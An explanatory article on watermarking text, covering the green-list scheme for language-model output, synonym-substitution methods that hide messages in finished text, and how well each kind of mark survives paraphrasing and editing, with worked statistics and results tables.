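# Semantic text watermarks: how marking meaning survives rewriting, and what the extra models cost

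## Why does rewriting erase an ordinary text watermark?

A text watermark is a hidden signal that lets whoever holds the key recognise a piece of writing later. *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermarking scheme as two programs, a generator that adds the mark and a detector that reports whether any given text contains it. Early schemes shifted lines of print by tiny distances, or swapped words for synonyms in a pattern that the owner could read back.

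Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gave text watermarks a new use, because the models' owners may want to know later which texts a machine wrote. According to Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Google and Anthropic use a watermark called SynthID-Text in Gemini and Claude, and OpenAI offers one called textGrain to developers who opt in. The European Union's AI Act obliges providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form.

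Ordinary text watermarks work on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes one at a time. They use a secret rule to nudge the model's choice of each token. The resulting signal survives copying and light editing. Rewording the text, which now takes one request to a chatbot, weakens it much more because it replaces many of the tokens that carry the signal. Semantic watermarks try to fix this by tying the signal to the text's meaning.

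### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the green-list watermark, which *Linguistic Holonomy and Statistical Watermarks* (2026) still describes as the dominant construction.

An unmarked model writes as follows. It gives every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, a score. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws the next token at random from them. The watermark acts between the scoring and the draw:

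1. Feed the token just written, together with a secret key, into a hash function. This function turns an input into a number that looks random but never varies for the same input.
2. Use that number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a share γ (gamma) of the vocabulary, often a half or a quarter.
3. Add a fixed bonus δ (delta) to the score of every green token.
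4. Turn the scores into probabilities, draw the next token, and begin again from there.

With a bonus of 2, a common setting, a green token becomes about 7.4 times as likely as a red token with the same original score. When many continuations are about equally good, the model usually picks a green token. When only one continuation makes sense, as with "Obama" after "Barack", that word's score is so far ahead that the bonus changes almost nothing. This protects quality but leaves only a weak mark in highly predictable text.

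Detection needs no language model. Someone with the key goes through the text, recomputes the split at each position from the token before it, and counts the green tokens. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will still land on green by luck, at a rate of about γ. The z-score expresses how far the actual count lies above that, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. In a 200-token text, with a green list that covers half the vocabulary, chance alone gives about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4, which here means more than about 128 green tokens. In theory, unmarked text exceeds that threshold about three times in 100,000. Their watermarked passages of this length averaged 159.5 green tokens, a z-score of about 8.4, and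 the detector caught 98.4% of them.

### One changed word

Suppose an editor replaces "approved" with "passed" in the sentence "The committee approved the budget on Friday". In this example, each word is one token and half the vocabulary is green. The colours in the table are invented.

| Word | Word that sets its split | Colour before | Colour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| committee | The | green | green |
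| approved → passed | committee | green | red |
| the | approved → passed | green | red |
| budget | the | red | red |
| on | budget | green | green |
| Friday | on | green | green |

The new word faces the same split as the old one, since "committee" still comes before it, but it has an even chance of being red. The next word, "the", gets a different split because the hash of "passed" is unrelated to the hash of "approved", so it also has an even chance of being red. Nothing changes from "budget" onwards. In this unlucky case both words turn red, and a single synonym takes the sentence from five green words out of six to three, the number expected by chance.

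A few such edits do little harm to the watermark in a long text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a passage of 1,000 tokens, all green at the start, in which an attacker changes 200. An attacker who does not know the lists turns about 200 tokens red on average, while one who knows them perfectly can turn 400 red, which still leaves a z-score of about 6.3. Detection starts to fail when hardly any pairs of neighbouring words remain intact.

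### Rewriting as a test

Researchers measure this by running watermarked text through automatic paraphrasers, a few of which appear repeatedly in the literature. Pegasus rewords one sentence at a time. Parrot also works sentence by sentence and keeps the sentences in order. DIPPER, a purpose-built model with 11 billion parameters, rewrites whole passages and has settings for how many words to change and how much to reorder. Researchers also prompt general chat models such as GPT-3.5 or Qwen to rewrite the text.

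Two detection measures also recur. TPR@1%, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, is the share of watermarked texts that the detector catches when its threshold wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, is the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance. AUC makes a detector look better than TPR@1% does because it includes performance at thresholds that would wrongly flag far too many human writers.

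Even the 1% false positive rate may not hold outside the laboratory. Many schemes guarantee their rate only on average over all possible keys, while a company uses one key. Dao and colleagues give an example in which nine keys in ten never flag human text and the tenth flags 10% of it. The average is 1%, but a company using the tenth key would have a false positive rate ten times the advertised one. When they tested the SynthID-Text detector on Python code, every key exceeded the advertised rate.

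In *SemField*, Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026) ran text with the green-list watermark through four rewriters. These are their results for text from OPT-1.3B, a small open model.

| Rewriter | AUC | TPR@1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 99.8% |
| Pegasus | 0.976 | 72.4% |
| Parrot | 0.981 | 80.4% |
| DIPPER | 0.912 | 35.0% |
| Chat model (Qwen, 27 billion parameters) | 0.681 | 4.2% |

When the chat model rewrote text from a second small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 10.6% remained detectable. The instruction asked for heavy rewording, telling the chat model to avoid the original words and phrases where possible, but such an instruction is easy to write.

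*SemStamp* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to isolating the cause. It used Pegasus to generate many paraphrases of each sentence, then kept the one that shared the fewest pairs of adjacent words with the original while staying close to its meaning. On news text, the green-list watermark's TPR@1% was 82.1% after ordinary Pegasus paraphrasing and 42.7% after the low-overlap version. Both versions used the same paraphraser and held meaning to nearly the same standard, but the second preserved fewer of the word pairs that the hash depends on. AUC fell much less, from 0.959 to 0.921.

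"Erase" is still a slightly strong word. In a follow-up paper, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, argue that rewriting dilutes the mark, because paraphrases tend to reuse names, long words and stock phrases from the original. Any remaining lean towards green will show up given enough text. If tokens are green a fraction ε (epsilon) more often than luck predicts, the length needed to reach a given z-score is

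T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

With half the vocabulary green and a detection threshold of 4, the detector needs roughly 45 tokens of fresh watermarked text with an ε of about 0.6. If a rewrite leaves ε at 0.1, meaning 55% of tokens are green instead of the 50% expected by chance, it needs 1,600. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that longer texts were easier to detect after rewriting, as they expected. After rewriting by GPT-3.5 or DIPPER, AUC stayed above 0.85 for 200-token texts and above 0.9 for 600-token ones.

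That is only partly reassuring, because most texts that anyone wants to check are not long, and chat models shorten what they rewrite, sometimes by more than half. A detector with an AUC of 0.9 can also have a poor catch rate at 1% false positives, as the DIPPER row above shows. The Qwen result is also far below the 2023 result for GPT-3.5, but the two studies used different models and settings, so the better rewriter may not explain the whole gap.

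### How far back to look

The designer of a green list can choose how many preceding tokens, h, go into the hash. The original experiments used h = 1.

A larger h makes the mark more fragile. A token still counts as evidence only if the editor hasn't changed it or any of the h tokens before it. If edits replace a random share e of the words, that happens with probability (1 − e)^(h+1), and the average z-score shrinks by the same factor. For the 200-token passage with a z-score of 8.4, replacing about 31% of the words brings the average down to the threshold of 4 when h = 1. It takes 22% when h = 2 and only 14% when h = 4. These figures are rough because real edits come in clumps, which destroy less of the evidence.

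A small h makes the green lists easier to discover. Someone who collects enough marked text can count which words follow a given word more often than expected, and so reconstruct its green list. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimated that reconstructing every list takes |V|^(1+h) tokens, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion for h = 1 and 125 trillion for h = 2. An attacker who knows the lists can remove the mark with well-chosen substitutions, or add it to text the model never wrote. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended an h of 2 or 3 as a compromise.

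At the lowest setting, h = 0, the hash ignores the context and the same green list applies at every position. Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) proposed this scheme, called Unigram, in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* and proved that it withstands twice as many edits as the h = 1 scheme. As the table of colours above shows, swapping "approved" for "passed" with a fixed list can change the colour of that word only. Reordering does no harm either. Unigram also survives a trick in which the user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis, which ruins every split that depends on the preceding token. When ChatGPT rewrote encyclopedia-style passages, Unigram had a TPR@1% of 86.6%, against 56.5% for h = 1. On answers to Reddit questions, the rates were 44.2% and 32.7%, so even the most robust setting missed more than half of those texts.

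The drawback is that the list is easy to guess, since an attacker need only look for words that appear too often. Zhao and colleagues concede this, but they consider robustness the most important property in practice and suggest changing the list from time to time.

*A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compares several of these settings in one experiment. The table gives TPR@1% after rewriting for 200-token texts from LLaMA-7B.

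| Preceding tokens hashed | GPT-3.5 | DIPPER, new wording | DIPPER, new wording and order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed list) | 59.0% | 71.5% | 76.5% |
| 1 | 53.5% | 45.0% | 47.0% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 22.0% | 15.0% |

They also tried to infer the lists by comparing the frequencies of 181 common words in marked and natural text. Here the ranking was reversed, and they recovered the rule more accurately when the hash used fewer tokens. More recently, *WeaveMark* (2026) compared contexts of two, three and four tokens and again found that scattered edits do sharply more damage as the context grows, but the effect of summarising changed little between two and three tokens. That would make sense if a summary replaces long stretches at once, since the new text carries no mark whatever the value of h.

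Better hashing reduces the trade-off. In their follow-up paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues hash each of the preceding four tokens separately and keep only the smallest result, so an edit to one of the four changes the split a quarter of the time. An outsider would still struggle to work out which token mattered. Combined with a rule that also hashes the candidate token itself, this method outperformed the original h = 1 scheme after GPT-3.5 rewriting. It still depends on exact tokens, though, so a rewrite that replaces all four scrambles the split.

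### From wording to meaning

A paraphraser can change every word but tries to keep the meaning. "Panel members signed off the spending plan last Friday" shares no pair of adjacent words with the sentence about the committee and its budget, so the green-list evidence is gone, but a reader would understand both as the same news. A semantic watermark makes the secret rule depend on that shared meaning.

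For this a computer needs a version of meaning it can calculate with. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a sentence encoder is a model trained to produce such lists so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The encoder that Hou and colleagues use turns each sentence into 768 of them. The usual yardstick for comparing two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction:

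cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the bottom divides by their lengths. The toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. The real encoder that Liu and colleagues chose, partly because it separates different texts well, still gave sentences an average similarity of 0.45. Even a good paraphrase moves the embedding a little.

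Some semantic watermarks choose synonyms at places in the text that edits seldom disturb, some use the embedding of the preceding text to decide which tokens to favour, and others accept or reject whole sentences by where their embeddings lie. All of them need an auxiliary model, meaning any model other than the text generator that is needed to write or detect the watermark. Examples are a sentence encoder, a model that proposes words for a blank, and a parser that analyses grammar. The green-list watermark needs no auxiliary model, and its detector uses only a key, a hash function and the generator's vocabulary. The detector of an embedding-based watermark has to run the encoder over every text it checks, and it must use the same encoder that was used when the text was written, because a different one would give the same sentence a different embedding.

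## How does swapping synonyms hide a message in a text?

Swapping synonyms to hide a mark is much older than the green list. If a writer and a reader agree that "approved" stands for 0 and "passed" for 1, the sentence "The committee passed its budget" contains one hidden bit, a 1. The swap happens after the text is written, so it works on a novel as well as on a chatbot's answer, and it needs no access to the chatbot's model. It can also carry a message, such as the ID number of the customer who received a particular copy, whereas the green list only shows that a mark is present.

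### Ambiguous words on purpose

Topkara, Topkara and Atallah (2006), in *The Hiding Virtues of Ambiguity*, took their synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups English words into sets with a shared meaning. A secret key selects part of the dictionary and colours its words, so that about half the usable synonyms of a word stand for 1 and the other half for 0. To write the message, the program replaces each usable word in the text with a synonym in the colour of the next bit. Someone with the key can then read the message by looking up the colours in order, without a language model or a copy of the original text.

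Anyone can attack such a mark by swapping synonyms at random. Topkara and colleagues tried to make this harder to do without damaging the text by preferring the most ambiguous replacement available. For example, WordNet lists "affect" and "touch" as synonyms of the verb "impact", and the program chooses "touch" because it has fifteen senses and "affect" has only five. A program trying to undo the swap has to work out which sense the writer meant, and a wrong guess damages the text. The researchers also kept substituting words after the message was complete, up to the most distortion the owner would accept, so that an attacker's further changes would spoil the text.

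Ambiguity makes the text harder for honest readers to understand too. One example replaces "cant", a slope in a road, with "bank", and the result is "the gas station is after the bank on highway 52". The defence also assumed that software is bad at telling word senses apart. That was reasonable in 2006, but a current chatbot can usually tell from the surrounding text which sense is meant.

The reader doesn't know which sense of a word is meant, and this also limits which words can carry a bit. A competition jury can become a "panel", but WordNet has no synonym for a jury in a courtroom. If "jury" stood for 1 and appeared in a trial report where the message needed a 0, the writer could not replace it. The program therefore leaves such words out, and only about 12% of the entries it coloured could carry a bit. To demonstrate the scheme, Topkara and colleagues hid 10 bits in a text of 1,815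 tokens, with at most 15 substitutions. People had already labelled the sense of each word in that text. For resilience, they calculated the damage an attacker should expect to do, but did not count how many bits survived an attack.

### Letting language models choose the words

A dictionary takes no account of the sentence. WordNet gives both "lead" and "blend" as synonyms of "go", and only the context shows which one fits. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a later scheme that found replacements by comparing word embeddings, but it had the same fault. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Tracing Text Provenance via Context-Aware Lexical Substitution*, turned to models that process the surrounding words as well. Later papers call their method ContextLS. It works through each sentence from left to right:

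1. Blank out a word and give BERT, a model that Google trained to fill in blanks, the original text together with the blanked copy. The original keeps the suggestions close to the missing word. Take the 32 likeliest words, leaving out other forms of the same word.
2. Put each suggestion into the sentence and run the old and new versions through RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with extra training in judging whether one sentence follows from another. This check matters because "love" and "hate" both fit the blank in "I ___ you". Keep the two best-scoring words, provided they score above 0.95.
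3. Put each of the two words into the sentence in turn and repeat steps 1 and 2. Continue only if both runs produce the same pair again and the original word is in it.
4. If the method skipped the preceding word, check that neither replacement would now make that word look like a carrier.
5. Sort the pair alphabetically. Write the first word for a 0 and the second for a 1, and leave the next word unchanged.

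Here, BERT is used to generate the substitute words, and RoBERTa is used to check whether they preserve the meaning. Anyone extracting the message has to run both models again, because the text doesn't list the synonym pairs.

Step 3 is needed because the reader has only the marked sentence. When "favorite" is the word to replace in "He watches his favorite show every night on time", the models suggest "favorite", "beloved" and "favored". Once "beloved" is in place, they suggest "beloved", "favored" and "loved", and a reader who sorts the wrong pair may get the wrong bit. ContextLS skips any word where this happens. It also gives the models only the words up to the target and the one after it. The words before the target are already final when the writer reaches it, so writer and reader work from the same context.

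Ten annotators rated how well the marked sentences kept their meaning, and ContextLS averaged 4.5 out of 5, against 2.8 for the method of Topkara and colleagues. The test covered only eight sentences from each dataset. ContextLS also scored higher on RoBERTa's own check of meaning, but this is weak evidence because ContextLS uses the same check to choose its words. The lack of a secret key in the published procedure is a more serious problem, because anyone can download the two models, read the bits and write others over them. Encrypting the message would hide its content but would not stop anyone from destroying it.

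### How much text an identifier needs

Suppose the message is 101 and the sentence is "The committee approved the budget after a long debate, and the chair thanked the staff for their quick work", in which three words pass every test. This table uses invented pairs.

| Original word | Word for 0 | Word for 1 | Bit to hide | Word written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approved | approved | passed | 1 | passed |
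| long | lengthy | long | 0 | lengthy |
| quick | quick | rapid | 1 | rapid |

The marked sentence reads "The committee passed the budget after a lengthy debate, and the chair thanked the staff for their rapid work". All three carrier words had to change here, but with a random message, about half the carriers already hold the right bit and stay as they are.

A choice between two words carries one bit, and a choice among k words carries log₂ k bits, so a choice among four equally good synonyms would carry two. A scheme's payload is the number of bits it hides per word. ContextLS hid from 0.080 bits per word in *Pride and Prejudice* to 0.105 in Wikipedia articles. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) reports a similar figure of one or two bits per sentence for edit-based marks in general.

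At 0.1 bits per word, a 32-bit identifier, enough to tell about 4.3 billion customers apart, needs

32 / 0.1 = 320 words

and changes about 16 of them. A 100-word email has room for 10 bits, or 1,024 different recipients. None of this leaves room for errors. Writing each bit three times and taking a majority vote would stretch the identifier to 960 words.

### A network that learns its own substitutions

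Abdelnabi and Fritz's *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer* (2020) replaced synonym lists with neural networks. One network was trained to hide a 4-bit message in a passage of about 80 words by altering it slightly, and another to recover the message. A third network learned to tell altered passages from untouched ones, which pushed the first towards changes that are hard to spot. Without the third network, the system began replacing "the" with rare words such as "Bunbury". Training also used a sentence encoder to help preserve meaning and a separate language model to help preserve grammar.

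The finished system mostly changes small function words, such as turning "built at the ruins" into "built on the ruins". Some changes introduce errors, as in "a population decline an workers left". Yang and colleagues say the system needs retraining for each style of text.

The reading network can also make mistakes on unedited text. It recovered 97% of bits correctly, where guessing would give 50%. If errors are independent, about one 4-bit message in nine contains a mistake. A 32-bit identifier would take eight passages, or 640 words, and would be recovered without error 38% of the time. Generating 30 versions of a passage and keeping the most fluent improved the writing but lowered bit accuracy to about 85%.

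Errors matter less when someone is checking one suspected identifier, because a partial match can be enough. A random 32-bit string matches a given identifier in 24 or more places only about 0.35% of the time. Searching a whole customer list is harder, because with 1,000 customers a provider should expect three or four matches that close by chance.

### Giving up the message

*Watermarking Text Generated by Black-Box Language Models* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), from largely the same group as ContextLS, had a more modest goal. The method is for a company that builds a product on someone else's model and receives only finished text, and the mark shows only that the text came from that company.

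The method hashes each word together with the word before it to get a random bit, so unmarked text has about as many 1s as 0s. For each noun, verb, adjective or other replaceable word with a 0, the program tries to find a synonym whose hash gives 1. BERT proposes the synonyms, RoBERTa compares the old and new sentences, and a mixture of BERT's internal representations and fixed word embeddings compares the two words. The detector counts the 1s and computes the same kind of z-score as for the green list. If 65 of 100 eligible words are 1s, z is 3.

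This method in effect applies the green list to text that has already been written. At each position, half the vocabulary is green, and the exact preceding word determines which half. Replacements must preserve the meaning, but reading the mark depends on the exact words.

A fast detector needs only the hash and a part-of-speech tagger. A precise detector runs the models again and ignores words that have no good synonym, since the writer could not have changed them. On one short passage about flocking animals, the probability of so many 1s arising by chance was 3.4% with the fast detector and 0.004% with the precise one, which is much slower.

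### Swapping the words back

An attacker can find the same synonyms as the writer, often with the same free models. Yang and colleagues used their own 2023 synonym generator to attack their mark, which almost disappeared when each word had a 50% chance of replacement. Each bit depends on two neighbouring words, so at that rate only about a quarter of the pairs would stay unchanged. Polishing the text with GPT-3.5 damaged the mark more than translating it into another language and back. Their robustness scores also use a lenient threshold that wrongly flags about 5% of unmarked texts.

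When a scheme hides a message using an ordinary synonym dictionary, swapping synonyms again can damage the message more than deleting words. Abdelnabi and Fritz built a simplified version of the 2006 scheme for comparison and found that random swaps removed some bits and added new ones, because some of the replacements were words from the coded list. Their own network's bit accuracy fell by at most 6.5% when they deleted or replaced up to a fifth of the words.

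The main protection of a keyed substitution mark is that an attacker without the key has to change many words to hit the ones that carry the message. ContextLS lacks this protection because an attacker can compute exactly which words carry the bits, and can scramble a 32-bit identifier by changing about 16 words in 320. The 2025 survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* still listed random synonym substitution and rewriting as open weaknesses of the whole family of methods.

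### Losing count

An editor can also destroy the message by accident. If someone cuts "lengthy" from the committee sentence, the reader finds two carriers instead of three and reads 11. In a random 32-bit identifier, losing the fourth carrier shifts the remaining 28 bits one place to the left, so only about half of them still match the original. Changing an unmarked word can have the same effect, because BERT and RoBERTa may then accept a different set of carriers.

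A message hidden with ContextLS can be recovered perfectly after the text is photographed, scanned or retyped, which leave the words unchanged. In *Robust Multi-bit Natural Language Watermarking through Invariant Features*, Yoo, Ahn and colleagues (2023) edited about 5% of the words in film reviews, discarding any edit that noticeably changed the sentence's embedding. ContextLS then picked out the same positions as before in 66% of cases after deletions, 65% after substitutions and 61% after insertions. To make the method more robust, they chose the positions using features that small edits seldom change.

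The learned network is less exposed to this problem because it processes a passage as a whole, without locating particular words. The black-box mark is also less exposed because all its carriers are supposed to hold a 1, so their order does not matter.

Long messages remain hard to recover from edited text, even with newer schemes. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) tested, at low-distortion settings, schemes that write a 32-bit message while the model generates the text. Once 10% of the words were edited, none of the schemes recovered the complete message, and after a chat model paraphrased the text, the recovered bits were close to random.

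### Substitution marks in 2025 and 2026

Recent substitution schemes mostly detect whether a mark is present. *LexiMark* (2025) is for authors who want to show that a company trained a model on their text. It replaces words with higher-entropy synonyms (roughly, ones that are harder to predict) from WordNet or BERT. *SSTMark* (2026), a paper about marking speech, describes a 2025 scheme by Hao and colleagues that combines synonyms taken from paraphrases with carefully chosen anchor positions.

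*Robust LLM Watermarking with Minimal Semantic Distortion for IP Protection* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeSeal, the most developed recent example. One tool finds names, dates and other entities, which SafeSeal leaves unchanged, and another finds the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. A small language model suggests synonyms, and the program filters them through WordNet and a similarity check. It then draws several candidates, favouring those closest in meaning, and runs a knockout tournament in which a keyed function scores each candidate 0 or 1 in every round. The winner goes into the text. SynthID-Text uses the same kind of tournament to choose tokens.

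SafeSeal detects its watermark with a trained network, built on a RoBERTa-type encoder, that takes the text and a key and estimates the probability that the two belong together. Unlike the earlier schemes, it doesn't need to find the marked words again. It caught 98.2% of marked texts before any attack, 92.2% after synonym substitution and 71.1% after DIPPER, while detection of the competing watermarks fell to between 2.7% and 12.6% after DIPPER. SIRA, an attack that rewrites the most informative parts of a text, cut SafeSeal's detection rate to 19.2%, but it also severely damaged the writing.

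However, no formula gives a trained detector's false alarm rate. SafeSeal's detector wrongly flagged 7.3% of unmarked texts from Mistral, a model it had not seen in training. That is well above the 1% rate at which researchers usually compare watermarks.

SafeSeal's substitutions are better than those of older schemes but still sometimes change the meaning. In one of its examples, "Rose said" becomes "Rose agreed", and "deals, breaks and giveaways" becomes "sales, changes and promotions". An older substitution watermark in the same comparison moved a growth figure from the second quarter to "the second half", the kind of error that protecting entities should prevent.

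SafeSeal can trace a text to a customer by giving each customer a separate key, but Dang and colleagues tested this with only two to five keys. Accuracy ranged from 88.8% to 91.6%.

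## How can a detector find the marked words again after an edit?

To read a message hidden in substituted words, a detector has to find those words and then work out which alternatives each was chosen from. A single edit can disrupt either step. SafeSeal avoids both steps by training a network to assess the passage as a whole. Yoo and colleagues kept the hidden message and tried to make each step reliable.

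### Landmarks in the text

They started from Cox and colleagues' 1997 principle for images, which is to put the mark in the parts of a picture that matter most to the eye. A pirate can then remove the mark only by damaging the picture's basic structure, which makes the picture less worth stealing.

The principle doesn't transfer directly to text. A slightly brighter pixel is hard to see, but readers will notice if a film review changes the name of the film, so the most important words can't carry bits. Yoo and colleagues leave these words unchanged, and their detector uses them as anchors to find the less important words that carry the message. The researchers call a feature invariant if it changes only when someone alters a large part of the text. An editor who wants to keep the text useful has reason to preserve such features, and the detector can work them out again from the edited copy.

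They tried two kinds of anchor. The keyword version uses a named entity recogniser to find people, places and titles, and YAKE, a keyword extractor that needs no training, to find other important words. A simple rule then picks the words to mark, such as the word next to each keyword.

The grammar version runs a dependency parser, which links each word to the word it depends on and labels the link. In "The committee approved the budget", it labels "committee" as the subject of "approved" and "budget" as its object. The method blanks out words with certain labels, in a fixed order of preference, until it has enough carriers. It never blanks a keyword. To set the order, the researchers blanked words of each type in 500 film-review sentences, used BERT to fill the blanks, and used RoBERTa to score how well each new sentence kept the original meaning. The types that scored best included the "there"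 of "there is", conjunctions such as "and", the "was" of a passive verb, and words such as "that" or "because" that introduce a clause. As a result, the grammar version mostly changes small connecting words.

### From blanks to bits

Once the method has its positions, it fills them. As in ContextLS, BERT proposes the words, a role called the infill model. Suppose the sentence is "The committee approved the budget despite public protests", the keywords are "committee" and "budget", and the rule blanks the word after each. With invented suggestions, the steps are:

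1. Ask BERT for the 32 likeliest words for each blank and discard unusable ones, such as punctuation and word fragments.
2. Keep the best few for each blank and sort them alphabetically. Here they are "approved" and "passed" for one blank, and "amid" and "despite" for the other.
3. Form every combination, which gives four sentences.
4. Run the position step on each new sentence and discard any in which it would now choose different blanks.
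5. Number the remaining sentences. If all four pass, they stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11.

The program hides 10 by writing "The committee passed the budget amid public protests". Step 4 replaces ContextLS's repeated checks with a single test of the whole sentence, which takes much less computation and allows more candidate words per blank. On film reviews, moving from two candidates to four raised the payload from 0.100 to 0.211 bits per word. The same change cut ContextLS's payload from 0.100 to 0.021 because fewer positions passed its stricter tests.

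If an editor cuts "public", the keywords stay the same, so the detector still blanks the right two words. But BERT's input is now slightly different, and its best suggestions for the first blank might be "passed" and "rejected". "Passed" would then come first alphabetically instead of second, and the detector would read 00.

### Measuring each step

Yoo and colleagues define a robustness score for each step. If S is the set of positions in the marked sentence and V the numbered list of possible sentences, and S′ and V′ are what the detector obtains after an edit, then

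R₁ = P(S′ = S)

R₂ = P(V′ = V)

R₁ is the chance of recovering exactly the same positions, and R₂ is the chance of recovering exactly the same list. The table gives both for IMDB film reviews with 5% of the words edited, before any retraining of BERT.

| Score | Edit | ContextLS | Keyword anchors | Grammar anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions (R₁) | Deletion | 65.6% | 94.4% | 92.1% |
| | Insertion | 60.8% | 95.5% | 95.9% |
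| | Substitution | 64.6% | 97.4% | 94.9% |
| Candidate list (R₂) | Deletion | 64.9% | 67.9% | 53.5% |
| | Insertion | 59.1% | 67.9% | 51.7% |
| | Substitution | 64.1% | 75.6% | 61.2% |

With anchors, the detector can usually find the marked words again after an edit. Across Wikipedia articles, *Dracula* and *Wuthering Heights*, it recovered their positions in 87% to 99% of cases. When the researchers doubled the editing rate to 10% on film reviews, the grammar anchors worked more than 90% of the time after insertions and substitutions but failed much more often after deletions. This fits how a parser works, since removing a word can leave others with nothing to attach to.

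The candidate list is far more fragile than the positions, and with grammar anchors it survived less often than ContextLS's list did. BERT chooses words based on the surrounding text, so an edit can reorder its suggestions even if the anchors stay intact. The new method also keeps up to four candidates for each blank, while ContextLS keeps two, so its lists can differ in more places. ContextLS loses almost nothing at this step because most of its failures happen earlier, at the position step.

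However, the detector can still read the correct bit after the list changes. If BERT's four suggestions are "approved", "backed", "passed" and "signed", and an edit changes "signed" to "supported" in that list, the other three words keep their places. R₂ counts this as a failure, although the detector would probably read the message correctly. This is why grammar anchors could have a worse R₂ than ContextLS and still make fewer bit errors.

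### Teaching BERT to ignore small edits

To steady the candidate lists, Yoo and colleagues trained BERT further on pairs of sentences, one clean and one edited. For each blank, BERT's suggestions form a probability distribution over words: p for the clean sentence and p̃ for the edited one. Training minimises

L = Σ KL(p̃ᵢ ‖ pᵢ)

where i runs over the blanks. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The training program treats the clean sentence's distribution as a fixed target and adjusts BERT until its suggestions for the edited sentence come closer to it. The target covers only the 32 likeliest words, because the watermark never uses the others.

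The blanks in training came from the same rule that places the watermark. Blanking random words instead reduced the payload and increased errors. After 2.5% of the words in film reviews were deleted, the bit error rate was 7.4% with the watermark's rule and 10.1% with random blanks.

Retraining raised R₂ by 11 percentage points on film reviews, 7 on Wikipedia, 14 on *Dracula* and 15 on *Wuthering Heights*, but barely changed R₁. Even after retraining, the detector recovered the exact list in only about two-thirds of the edited film-review sentences. Retraining hardly helped ContextLS, which was still losing its positions.

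The researchers trained a separate model for each collection, using the same kinds of edits as in the tests. For the novels, they trained on the first 40% of the book and tested on the rest. These are favourable conditions, but retraining also helped slightly with typing errors, which the training edits did not include. With neighbouring letters swapped in 5% of the words, retraining lowered the bit error rate from 16.7% to 14.2%.

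### How many bits survive

The bit error rate is the share of message bits the detector reads wrongly. A detector that guesses gets about half of them wrong. These are the rates for film reviews.

| Words edited | Edit | ContextLS | Grammar anchors | Grammar anchors, retrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Deletion | 21.9% | 10.0% | 7.4% |
| 2.5% | Insertion | 30.3% | 15.3% | 10.6% |
| 2.5% | Substitution | 27.3% | 13.3% | 11.0% |
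| 5% | Deletion | 39.2% | 27.7% | 20.0% |
| 5% | Insertion | 35.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| 5% | Substitution | 34.3% | 22.0% | 17.7% |

Averaged over the four collections, three kinds of edit and two editing rates, the full method's bit error rate was 16.8 percentage points lower than that of ContextLS. It also hid more data, from 0.114 bits per word in *Wuthering Heights* to 0.146 in *Dracula*, compared with 0.076 to 0.100 for ContextLS. Neither method made errors on unedited text.

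The anchored method had a smaller advantage over a learned network. Yoo and colleagues retrained Abdelnabi and Fritz's network to hide 0.1 bits per word, twice its original rate. The network misread 26.4% of the bits in unedited Wikipedia text, which rules it out for most uses. But edits raised its error rate only slightly. With 5% of the words deleted, it misread 28.4% of the bits, compared with 28.2% for the anchored method.

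The edits in these tests were also light. The program rounded the number of edits in each sentence to a whole number, so a sentence of fewer than 20 words went through the 2.5% test unchanged. The 7.4% in the table therefore averages edited sentences with unedited ones. The program also threw out edited versions whose embedding had a cosine similarity below 0.98 to the original.

That figure is still too high for an identifier. A 100-word passage of film review holds about 14 bits, enough to tell 16,384 customers apart. If errors strike independently, the chance that all 14 bits survive is

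(1 − 0.074)¹⁴ ≈ 0.34

or about one passage in three. At the 20% error rate for 5% deletions, it is about one in 23. Real errors clump in the edited sentences, which makes a perfect reading somewhat likelier than this, but still not dependable.

The message needs error correction, which adds redundant bits so the detector can repair some mistakes. For example, the watermark could repeat the message, and the detector could take a majority vote on each bit.

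| Copies of a 14-bit message | Words needed | All correct at 7.4% error | All correct at 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 100 | 34% | 4% |
| 3 | about 290 | 80% | 21% |
| 5 | about 490 | 95% | 43% |

Some codes are more efficient than repetition, but every code leaves less room for the payload. Putting the copies of each bit in different sentences also helps, since one edit can spoil several neighbouring bits.

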